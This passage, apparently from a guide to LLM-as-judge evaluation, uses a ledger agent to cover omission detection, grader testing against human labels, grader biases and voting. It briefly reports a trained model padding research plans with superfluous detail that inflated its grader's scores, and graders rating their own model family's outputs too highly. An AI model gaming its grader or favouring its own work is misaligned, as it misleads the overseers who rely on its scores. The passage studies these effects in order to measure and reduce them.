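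When the evidence was supplied and the 9-billion-parameter model filled every role, the proposers put forward 388 findings. The auditor judged that 129 of them favoured neither side and 27 favoured the opposite side. So the proposers and the auditor disagreed about what the quoted words showed in about 40% of the findings, even though both were the same model. Searching for the quoted words could not detect these disagreements.

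The auditor makes mistakes too. When the evidence was withheld, the procedure still reached 38 definite verdicts. One claim was "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals." The unrelated passages included an answer about the source of a different story, "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it accurately against the claim, the auditor agreed that it identified the source as a prank website, and the code recorded "refuted". A ledger grader could make the same error by citing a sentence about a duplicated invoice in July to explain the March discrepancy. To prevent this, the second reader needs to see the text around the quotation and be asked explicitly what the quotation refers to.

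This checking added little accuracy. When the researchers replaced the 9-billion-parameter model's verdict with the procedure's wherever the procedure reached one, correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 for a similar number of tokens. The quotations do provide a record that a person can inspect.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

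An obvious remedy for a grader that sometimes decides without evidence is to let it answer that it can't tell. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, using 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions. They turned the answer options into 3,996 hypotheses and had models judge each one true or false, with and without a third choice, UNKNOWN. In one version, the models had to rely on a supplied explanation of the medical reasoning, which served as the record. In the other, they used their own knowledge.

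| Model and evidence | Accuracy, true or false only | Accuracy with UNKNOWN allowed | Share decided | Accuracy on those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, supplied explanation | 95.6% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, supplied explanation | 93.7% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.5, own knowledge | 88.9% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 89.7% |

The third column counts every UNKNOWN as wrong, so it is lower than the second. The last column excludes those cases. With the supplied explanation, GPT-5.5 declined to judge 3.2% of the hypotheses, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.4 points higher than when it had to answer everything.

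The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the model would have been right on the hypotheses it marked UNKNOWN. If it answered the other hypotheses equally well in both tests, the declined ones account for the whole 2.7-point difference between 95.6% and 92.9%, and it would have been right on about 2.7 / 3.2 = 84% of them. The declined cases were harder than the rest, but most of those a reviewer checked would be ones the model could have answered correctly. When GPT-5.5 relied on its own knowledge, the same calculation gives about 52%, so an UNKNOWN there was a much better sign that the model would have been wrong.

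The label definitions may also have mattered. In one of the study's prompts, FALSE means "contradicted or not supported" and UNKNOWN means "cannot be inferred confidently". A hypothesis that the explanation never mentions fits both. A grader following this prompt could mark most hypotheses that lack evidence FALSE and use UNKNOWN only for unclear cases. Limiting FALSE to contradictions would remove the overlap.

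Ranjan and colleagues then used UNKNOWN as a signal to fetch more evidence. In this test, GPT-5.5 first wrote its own explanation and judged each option against it. Whenever it answered UNKNOWN, a program looked up the option in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, and the model judged all the options for that question again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. On a sample of 100 questions, judging again without the SNOMED CT material corrected the verdict on only one of the 400 options.

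That is a good reason to respond to "unknown" with new evidence instead of repeating the question, and to include the reason for the failure when rerunning the grader after a failed quotation. But the definitions may not account for the whole gain. The gain amounts to about 168 hypotheses, and only 64 of those that became correct had been UNKNOWN. The rest were other options from the same questions. The second-round prompt shows all the options together and states that exactly one is correct, which could help the model even without the definitions. A grader checking independent assertions wouldn't have that clue.

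### Why omissions are harder to find

The grader can compare a sentence that gives the wrong month for a discrepancy with the ledger, but if the summary leaves the discrepancy out, no sentence looks wrong.

AbsenceBench (2025) measured this weakness in its simplest form by giving models an original document and an edited copy and asking them to identify the changes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that models found added text with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of document, but that scores fell by 56.9% on average when text had been removed. AbsenceBench's explanation is that language models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Models did better when a marker showed where text was missing, but a grader can't rely on markers because nobody knows in advance where the gaps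 are.

Those scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, but Fox and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic task. They studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox's contact address is at the company Composo, and the researchers developed the two methods that did best in their tests.

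To test graders, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. Notes written by doctors couldn't serve as the standard, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the consultation, on average seven to eleven times per note. The researchers therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match the list, and then made one change to a copy. The copy lacked a fact in 298 of the resulting 500 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202.

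The researchers tried eight designs for a grader that reads the transcript and scores the note. They measured how often each design scored the flawed copy below the good one, where guessing gives 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In practice, a grader gets one note, with no better copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

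Changing the prompt's wording or taking a vote among several verdicts made a grader raise more or fewer warnings, but didn't make the warnings much better at separating incomplete notes from complete ones. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors.

### Turning an omission into a presence check

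Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with two narrower tasks. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether the note states each one. An omission then appears as a specific fact that the grader can't match to a passage in the note.

They built this as a pipeline that checks each fact separately. They also built a version that uses a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, to instruct the model to do the same work in one call.

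| Method | Notes with omissions detected | False alarms on complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both the pipeline and the single call still miss most omissions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 25 of them and 24 complete notes, while the single call would flag 37 of them and 56 complete notes. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note, but each of its warnings includes the missing fact and how serious the loss is, so a reviewer can check it quickly. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary grader reached opposite conclusions, a physician agreed with the pipeline every time, although the physician co-wrote the study.

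Giving the grader the list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Giving it the list and asking only for an overall verdict is therefore not enough.

Both methods failed when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. For example, a note might omit a finding from the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. A grader that checks only whether the fact is in the note can find that mention and pass the note. If the location matters, the assertion probably has to name it, as in "the examination section records the finding". The settings that worked on the test notes also didn't work on notes from commercial scribes, and the researchers had to recalibrate the single call before it worked on them.

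### The method applied to A2

The firm's final wording of A2 is already a presence check, because it names the duplicated invoice as the cause. It can detect only that one omission, though. If the firm also wants to know whether the summary leaves out anything else the client needs, it can extend the method:

1. A model lists the relevant facts from the ledger and the transcript. It shouldn't see the summary, or it may list only what the agent chose to include.
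2. An accountant marks the facts that the client needs, since a good summary leaves many others out.
3. The grader takes each required fact and returns either a quotation from the summary or "not stated".
4. Code checks the quotations, and a person looks at the facts marked "not stated".

The second step needs a person because models disagree about what is important. Fox and colleagues found low agreement (a kappa of 0.18) when two models graded the importance of the same clinical details. Kappa was 0.66 with a written guide, although that comparison also used different models and details. The accountant should therefore write down the reasons for keeping or dropping a fact. If the firm runs the agent 50 times on the same ledger, the accountant only has to make the list once.

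Suppose the agent writes: "We corrected a problem in the March accounts. We also removed the second copy of a supplier's invoice, and the year now balances." The results might be:

| Required fact | Quotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The March accounts contained a discrepancy | "a problem in the March accounts" | Pass |
| The duplicated invoice caused it (A2) | "removed the second copy of a supplier's invoice" | Fail |
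| The agent removed the duplicate | "removed the second copy of a supplier's invoice" | Pass |
| The correction lowered March expenses by $1,200 | None | Not stated |

Both quotations exist, so all three that the grader returned pass the code check. Failing A2 requires understanding what the words mean. The summary mentions a duplicated invoice but doesn't connect it with March, and "also" suggests it was a separate matter. A lenient grader would probably pass A2 based on the same quotation. The firm can reduce that risk by adding this summary to the assertion as an example of a fail.

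A grader asked only a general question about completeness tends to overlook a gap like the missing amount. Since "not stated" comes with no quotation, code can't confirm it directly, but it can search the summary for "1,200" and send any sentence containing it back to the grader. If the summary text is complete and neither the code nor the grader finds the amount, the firm can record a fail.

Longer lists of required facts cause more false alarms. If the grader misses 1% of the facts that are present, and its errors are independent, a complete summary with ten required facts has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With 50 facts, the chance is about 39%. The firm should keep the list to what the client needs.

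## Testing the grader against human labels

An evaluator can find out how accurate a grader is by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute, because a model that is lenient on one task can be strict on another. For the ledger agent, the test could run like this:

1. The firm draws a sample of outputs from real runs and makes sure it contains enough failures.
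2. Two accountants label every assertion separately. They work from the same record and written rules as the grader, and they see neither its verdicts nor each other's.
3. The firm measures how often the accountants agree on each assertion. They then settle their disagreements by going back to the record, and write down the rule they used.
4. The grader judges the same assertions. The firm calculates pass recall and fail recall for each one, and counts "unknown" verdicts and unusable replies separately.
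5. If the firm changes the prompt after reading the errors, it tests the new prompt on labelled cases that it hasn't used yet.

Labelling has to be blind because a grader's explanation usually sounds plausible. An accountant who reads it first may agree with it even when it is wrong, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

Good labels are expensive. For RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues tried out four or five professional annotation teams for each kind of output and hired the most accurate. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per assertion. At that rate, 200 ledger verdicts would take one person about 40 hours, though checking a short client summary should take less time than checking a long coding transcript.

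If the agent rarely fails, a random sample will contain few failures. The firm can add runs from an older version of the agent or plant faults in good runs, as Mohammadi and Ghafouri did. It should report those results separately, since planted faults may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

The firm could also label a larger share of the outputs the grader failed than of those it passed, but this distorts recall unless the firm corrects for it. In the earlier table of 200 verdicts, the grader failed 22 assertions and passed 178. Suppose the accountants label all 22 fails and a random half of the passes. They'll find 18 real failures among the fails and about 11 among the passes, which suggests a fail recall of 18 / 29 = 62%. But they checked only half the passes, so each of those 11 should count twice, which gives the correct figure of 18 / 40 = 45%.

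### What 40 failures can show

The grader in that table caught 18 of 40 failures, a fail recall of 45%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 60%. The interval for pass recall is much narrower, from 94% to 99%, because it is based on 160 cases. The table shows how the interval for fail recall narrows with more assertions if fail recall stays at 45% and a fifth of assertions fail.

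| Failures in the sample | Verdicts to label | 95% interval for fail recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 26% to 66% |
| 40 | 200 | 31% to 60% |
| 100 | 500 | 36% to 55% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 40% to 50% |

These intervals assume the cases are independent. The firm's 200 verdicts come from only 50 runs of the same task, and one bad run may fail several assertions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

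Results for a single assertion are weaker still. Suppose only two of the 40 failures are on A4 (the summary discloses no employee's salary), and the grader catches both. A grader that catches 22% of leaks would catch both one time in 20. For a rare but serious failure, planting faults may be the only practical way to get enough cases.

### Comparing the grader with a person

People don't agree perfectly either, so it is reasonable to ask whether the grader agrees with them as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. With three accountants and 100 assertions, it works as follows:

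1. Set accountant 1 apart. On each assertion, see whether the grader or accountant 1 agrees better with the other two accountants. The better one gets a point, and if they do equally well, both get one.
2. Subtract the grader's share of points from accountant 1's.
3. Use a paired t-test to check that the difference is below a chosen margin, ε. The margin lets the grader be slightly worse than a person, because it is cheaper.
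4. Repeat this for accountants 2 and 3. The grader can replace a person if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose accountant 1 gets 94 points, the grader gets 90, and the firm has set ε at 0.1. The difference of 0.04 is below the margin, but its standard error is also 0.04. That gives t = (0.04 − 0.10) / 0.04 = −1.5 and a p-value of about 0.07, so the grader doesn't succeed at the usual 5% level. If the same rates held over 200 assertions, the p-value would be about 0.02 and the grader would succeed.

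A grader can pass this test without detecting any failures. If only 5% of assertions fail, a grader that marks every assertion as passed may disagree with the accountants no more often than they disagree with each other. The firm therefore also needs to report fail recall, the share of failed assertions that the grader catches.

The test also needs the same people to label many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares agreement among the labels before and after the replacement. The model is acceptable if the replacement doesn't meaningfully lower agreement.

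### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements come from slips that a second look resolves. Others remain because the assertion leaves room for opinion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people with a software background judged 24 explanations of why a program had failed. On brevity, one of the criteria, they gave a pass 58% of the time and weren't unanimous about any explanation. A grader that chose the more popular verdict on each explanation would have matched 66.7% of their individual labels, which is the realistic maximum for this criterion.

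The firm should first try to make such an assertion more specific. "The summary is brief" could become a limit of 200 words, which code can check. If competent accountants still disagree, a majority label would hide that both verdicts are reasonable. The firm can mark these cases as disputed, leave them out of the main recall figures and show how much they could change those figures.

Suppose the accountants agree on 34 failures, of which the grader catches 17, and can't agree on 12 other assertions, of which the grader passes 11 and fails one. Fail recall is 50% without the disputed cases. It would be 18 / 35 = 51% if the grader were right about every disputed case, and 17 / 45 = 38% if it were wrong about every one. With a gap that large, the firm should work on the assertions before the grader.

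### RuVerBench's results

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench. The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of assertion for each kind of output. The last two rows show how the two groups of human annotators scored against the final labels.

| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
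| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The two human groups average 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding, and the best grader on each scores about the same. On coding, however, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the internal group but more than five points lower than the hired annotators, whom Peng and colleagues had selected for accuracy and trained.

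The comparison also favours people slightly. The researchers rechecked only the labels on which the two groups disagreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the official answer, and any grader that gave the right verdict was marked wrong.

GPT-5.4's lead over the other models on coding is uncertain too. Only 145 of the 843 coding assertions fail, about 36 per category, so sampling error could explain a three-point gap.

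A grader can have a good overall score and still be weak in one category. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on the format of research reports but 86.4 on their logic. On coding transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on assertions about planning but 72.1 on those about tool use. So a firm choosing a grader to check assertion A3 (the agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit) should look at the tool-use scores.

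Peng and colleagues call the two main patterns in the graders' errors **partial satisfaction** and **requirement expansion**. For example, A2 requires the summary to state the cause of the March discrepancy. A grader makes a partial satisfaction error if it passes a summary that only mentions a problem in March, and a requirement expansion error if it fails a summary for leaving out the invoice number.

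How strictly a model grades can depend on the material. GPT-5.4 graded coding transcripts strictly but often accepted near-matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7, usually permissive, was strict about the reports' facts and formatting.

Leading models also made mostly different errors. Between pairs of models drawn from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. If the overlap is shared errors divided by all the errors that either model made, two graders with 100 errors each would share about 28 on research reports. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the assertion. But if the errors were unrelated, they would overlap by only about 4% at these models' error rates, so some assertions seem to be hard for all three. Comparing two models' verdicts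 will therefore expose many errors but not all.

RuVerBench covers only two kinds of work. RubricEval, an earlier test set, also checks verdicts on single criteria, but Peng and colleagues note that it covers short chat answers and has few human labels. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports high agreement between experts and GPT-5 mini, which saw a response and one criterion but not the original task. This setup requires criteria that make sense without the task.

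Accurate verdicts are also of limited use if the grader is checking the wrong assertions. On ProfBench, a set of professional tasks, Tkachenko and colleagues had the same grader score responses from eight models twice, once against expert-written criteria and once against criteria generated by their own method. The two rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean an identical order.

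### Why studies disagree

Other comparisons with people give much worse results than RuVerBench, and they disagree about whether graders are too lenient or too strict.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Experts labelled almost 6,000 comments from six models as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code the student hadn't written. Fourteen models then judged the same comments.

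In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts checked plans from the trained and original models against a list of requirements. Three model graders checked the same requirements.

| Study and task | Share that people failed | Pass recall | Fail recall |
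|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: is the comment valid? | 7.5% | Above 96% for most models | Below 25% for most models |
| Goel and colleagues: does the plan meet the requirement? | 20% to 26% | 22% to 49% | 89% to 98% |
| Porbeck and colleagues: is the explanation brief? | 42% | Not reported; graders passed 90% overall | Not reported |

Differences between models can't explain the contrast between the first two rows, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies. It passed 46.5% of the invalid comments on programming feedback, even though it was the strictest of the 14 models. On research plans, it was the most lenient of the three models but still rejected more than half of the requirements that experts considered met.

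**The standard for a pass** explains much of the graders' strictness on research plans. Goel and colleagues report that the experts usually accepted a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The model graders had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, on matters such as detail, justification and cost, and could pass the requirement only if they found no violation. A plan that met a requirement in an expensive way could therefore satisfy the experts but not the grader. If experts passed about 80% of requirements, a grader with GPT-5-Thinking's recalls would pass only about 25%. The low pass recall thus reflects both different standards and grader errors. To separate the two, the researchers would have to give experts and graders the same rule.

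The task is the most likely reason for the leniency on programming feedback. To reject a comment, a grader often has to work out what the student's program does and notice that the suggested fix won't work. If it can't, it will have trouble telling a wrong comment from a right one. By contrast, most RuVerBench assertions are about whether a report or transcript contains something, so the grader can find the answer in the text.

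**The share of failures** can't directly change either recall, because pass recall uses only the cases that people passed and fail recall uses only the cases they failed. It does affect accuracy, as in the ledger example. On Jain and colleagues' data, a grader with 96% pass recall and 25% fail recall would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed everything.

Rare failures also weaken Porbeck and colleagues' more favourable results. They conclude that graders are reliable on three other criteria, such as whether an explanation identifies the problem, because average agreement with people was 74% to 88%. But on all three, a grader that passed every explanation would have agreed with people more often than the graders did on average. Grok 4.1 Fast passed every explanation on one of these criteria, whether the explanation suggests useful next steps, and agreed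 with people 90.3% of the time. At least half of the participants passed every explanation on these three criteria, so the study could hardly test whether a grader recognises a bad one.

**The model's age** clearly matters in RuVerBench. Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, scored 88.1 on research reports, while Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model of similar size, did little better than guessing. The models in *Beyond Consensus*, which range from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all older than the best ones in RuVerBench, so newer models may well catch more invalid comments. But age isn't a full explanation, because Porbeck and colleagues used fairly recent models, which still passed far more explanations on brevity than people did. They ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly used high ones, so reasoning effort may account for part of the difference.

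**Errors in the human labels** reduce measured fail recall most when failures are rare. Suppose 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, and experts catch all of them but also wrongly reject 2% of the valid ones. A perfect grader would then agree with only 75 of about 94 "invalid" labels, so its fail recall would appear to be 80%. Label errors alone can't explain a figure of 25%, because a perfect grader would score that low only if three quarters of the experts' "invalid" labels were wrong.

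The programming study also shows why the firm should count unusable replies. About 9.7% of the graders' verdicts had missing or mismatched fields, so the researchers couldn't match them to a comment. Treating those replies as fails would have made the graders look stricter, and dropping them could hide a problem with particular kinds of output.

### Preference for long answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a grader's biases from its ordinary errors. A grader is biased when something irrelevant changes its verdict while the quality of the answer stays the same. Length bias, for example, means favouring a longer answer that is no better than a shorter one. The paper's test set, like most research on this bias, concerns choices between whole answers.

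When outputs are checked against separate assertions, a longer output can legitimately pass more often because it covers more of what the assertions require. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer when they trained a model to satisfy as many requirements as possible. They attribute this both to the wider coverage of long plans and to graders' known tendency to score longer outputs higher, and they then limited each plan to 750 words.

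Even with the limit, the model overfit to its grader. After about 120 training steps, scores from the grader used in training kept rising, while those from a stronger model stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The final version came from step 100, before this divergence. Experts preferred its plans overall but more often found the original model's plans clearer and more feasible. These results suggest that a grader can reward unnecessary detail even when it judges one requirement at a time, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of length.

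The firm can test for length bias by taking summaries that fail A2, adding a paragraph of accurate but irrelevant bookkeeping to each, and grading both the originals and the longer versions again. If more of the longer versions pass, the grader is responding to length. The firm also needs a length limit to discourage padding, because none of A1 to A4 penalises a ten-page summary.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

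A grader can favour its own model's work even when it checks each assertion separately. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this bias on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed criteria. Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, and other Gemma models also tended to overestimate models from their family. The bias was stronger on negative criteria, which describe faults that a response should avoid. It was relatively weak on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A grader from the agent's own model family is therefore riskier to use for A4 than for A1.

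In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked whole answers to medical questions, and every one placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so using another model from the agent's family as the grader doesn't avoid the bias.

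Comparing pass rates alone can miss this bias or suggest it where there is none. GPT-5 mini wrote all 24 explanations in Porbeck and colleagues' study, yet on every criterion it passed fewer of them than the other two graders did. It may have graded its own work more strictly, or it may be a stricter grader of any text. To find out which, the firm needs human-labelled outputs from at least two model families, judged by a grader from each. If a grader misses more failures in its own family's outputs, and the other grader doesn't also miss more there, the first grader is probably favouring its own family.

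## Repeating the grading and combining verdicts

A test against human labels shows how the grader did on one occasion. If the firm grades the same outputs again, some verdicts will change, and more may change with a new prompt or model. The firm needs to know how many change in each case to judge whether repeated grading is worth paying for, and whether a higher pass rate comes from a change in the agent or in the grader.

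### Why verdicts change

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reach different verdicts from the same prompt. Many of these differences cancel out in an overall score. When Peng and colleagues had six models grade the same coding transcripts more than once, each model's balanced accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points.

Prompt wording can matter much more. In one case, strict wording raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Other prompt changes make little difference. When Tkachenko and colleagues compared their own grading prompt with an existing one, GPT-5 mini's kappa with experts was 0.581 with theirs and 0.549 with the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.58 with both.

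The choice of model affects how strict the grading is. Tkachenko and colleagues had three models grade the same saved answers to health questions, which came from two versions of a chatbot:

| Grader | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

The strictest and most lenient graders' scores are 17 points apart, but all three graders score version 2 about three points higher than version 1. Someone who compared version 1 under Gemini with version 2 under Claude would conclude that the chatbot had become much worse. Using the same grader doesn't always make a comparison fair, though, because the GPT-4o judge in Lù and colleagues' study overrated some agents far more than others.

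The fourth source is an update to the model behind the grader. Nagl cites a finding that updates shifted graders' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. He doesn't name the models or the task, and the figure is the largest shift rather than a typical one. A shift of that size could lower an exam answer's score from 600 points to 467, below a pass mark of 500.

Human examiners have the same problem, since their severity can drift as they mark. Some exam boards detect this by mixing in hidden scripts with known scores. The firm can similarly keep a set of human-labelled outputs and regrade them whenever the grading model changes. It should also record the model version and prompt used for each verdict. If the pass rate rises from 89% to 93% in the month of an update, regrading last month's outputs with the updated model will show how much of the rise came from the grader.

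### A small experiment to separate the sources

Nagl proposes grading a sample of exam scripts several times, with two models and with each version of the marking scheme. For the ledger task, the firm could take 100 human-labelled assertions and grade each one three times with every combination of two models and two prompts. That would produce 1,200 verdicts, but people would have to label only the 100 assertions.

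The firm then takes pairs of verdicts on the same assertion and counts how often they differ. The results might be:

| Pairs of verdicts | Share that differ | Excess over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 4% | |
| Same model, different prompts | 7% | 3 points |
| Different models, same prompt | 12% | 8 points |

The first row measures sampling alone. Sampling also contributes to the other two rows, so the firm has to subtract it. Suppose a grader passes an assertion with probability *p* in one set-up and *q* in another. Then

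- two verdicts from different set-ups differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- two verdicts from the same set-up differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the first and 2*q*(1 − *q*) in the second.

Subtracting the average of the two same-set-up figures from the first leaves an excess of exactly (*p* − *q*)². This is zero if changing the set-up makes no difference, and 1 if one set-up always passes the assertion and the other always fails it. An average excess of 8 points could mean that the two models firmly disagree about eight of the 100 assertions, or that they differ slightly on many more.

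Testing all four combinations matters because a prompt can help one model and hurt another, as strict wording did on RuVerBench. With 100 assertions, a 3-point excess may come from only a few, so the firm shouldn't conclude much from small differences.

The human labels show which set-up is more accurate. Nagl warns against choosing the set-up with the least variation, because a poor marking scheme can cause the same error on every script.

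### How often graders repeat a verdict

Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion. They report a mean kappa of 0.943 between pairs of runs and 97.2% agreement. The agreement figure is probably also an average over pairs of runs, because kappa would be about 0.97 or higher if all eight runs had matched on 97.2% of the criteria. The share of criteria with eight identical verdicts is therefore probably lower.

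*FinResearchBench II* reports a weaker result, with three runs giving identical verdicts on 90.99% of 6,625 criteria for financial reports. Part of the gap arises because all three verdicts had to match. When the runs disagreed, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differed. Agreement between pairs of runs was therefore 1 − 0.0901 × 2/3 = 94.0%, about three points below GPT-5 mini's figure.

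Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. GPT-5 mini judged one expert-written criterion at a time, while the grader in *FinResearchBench II* received around 100 model-written criteria in a single prompt, before the researchers had removed the unclear ones. Verdicts were most stable for criteria about following instructions, where 93.2% were identical, and least stable for criteria about a report's insight, where 90.0% were. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much grading many criteria at once contributed.

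Ghafouri's clinical judges, at 93.4%, were also below GPT-5 mini, while code repeats every verdict exactly.

Human graders also disagree with each other. Kappa was 0.808 between the two groups that labelled RuVerBench. Disagreement can be much greater when people grade long answers without a marking scheme. Nagl describes a study by Hufeld (2024) in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German law scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

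It is harder to say how well people repeat their own grading. In a study by Cope and colleagues (2026), also described by Nagl, a law professor regraded one exam question. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A grader can agree with itself much more than it agrees with experts. GPT-5 mini's kappa was 0.943 with itself but 0.581 with the experts, so repeated runs would leave most of its disagreements with them in place. On a subset of 367 criteria, it still agreed with the experts more often (72.5%) than a group of non-experts did (64.0%).

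### What voting can repair

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to run the grader several times and take the majority. Peng and colleagues give the formula for an odd number of votes, *k*. If each vote is independent and correct with probability *p*, the majority is correct with probability

P(correct) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*), summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* votes are correct. Voting helps when *p* is above one half and does harm when it is below.

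In one case from the ledger task, the agent reran the reconciliation, but the command is deep in a long transcript, and the grader misses it in one attempt out of five. In another, the summary gives the cause as "a data-entry error in March", which isn't specific enough for A2, but the grader accepts it in nine attempts out of ten.

| Votes | Correct on the buried rerun | Correct on the vague cause |
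|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.1% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings nearly eliminates errors on assertions the grader usually gets right, but makes errors nearly certain on those it usually gets wrong. Fixing those errors requires changing the grader's instructions. As the number of votes grows, the majority verdict's accuracy approaches the share of assertions the grader gets right more than half the time.

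The firm can estimate that limit by grading its 200 labelled assertions five times and checking the majority verdicts against the labels. It should rerun all 200, not just the 26 that the grader got wrong in the first run, because some wrong verdicts will become right by chance and some right ones will become wrong.

A majority vote of three often takes only two calls, because the third can't change the result if the first two verdicts match. At GPT-5 mini's rate of agreement, the firm would need the third call for about 3% of assertions.

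### RuVerBench's voting test

Peng and colleagues tested up to nine votes on a fifth of RuVerBench at temperature 1, which lets verdicts vary. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding transcripts, in points, compared with a single vote.

| Model | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
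| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

The average gain was 1.6 points with three votes, 1.9 with five, and 1.6 with nine. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B kept improving, but each extra vote added little. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes and checking whether more are worth the cost.

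GPT-OSS-120B got worse because it was usually wrong on 19.8% of the assertions. On those, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. The figure for nine votes is zero only because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the assertions into "usually right" and "usually wrong".

The 3.6-point drop is uncertain because the sample is as small as in the batching and wording tests. One or two changed verdicts in the smallest category could account for all of it.

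### Voting across different models

Different models make partly different errors, so a panel can correct some errors that one model would repeat. Averaging makes human grades more stable. In a study by Klein and Hart (1968) that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

A panel of graders doesn't correct a tendency that its members share. Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of 14 models on programming feedback. Individually, most of the models accepted more than three quarters of the invalid comments, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. If each model had caught 25% independently of the others, a majority vote would have caught about 4%. The models therefore tended to catch and miss the same comments, presumably catching the obvious ones.

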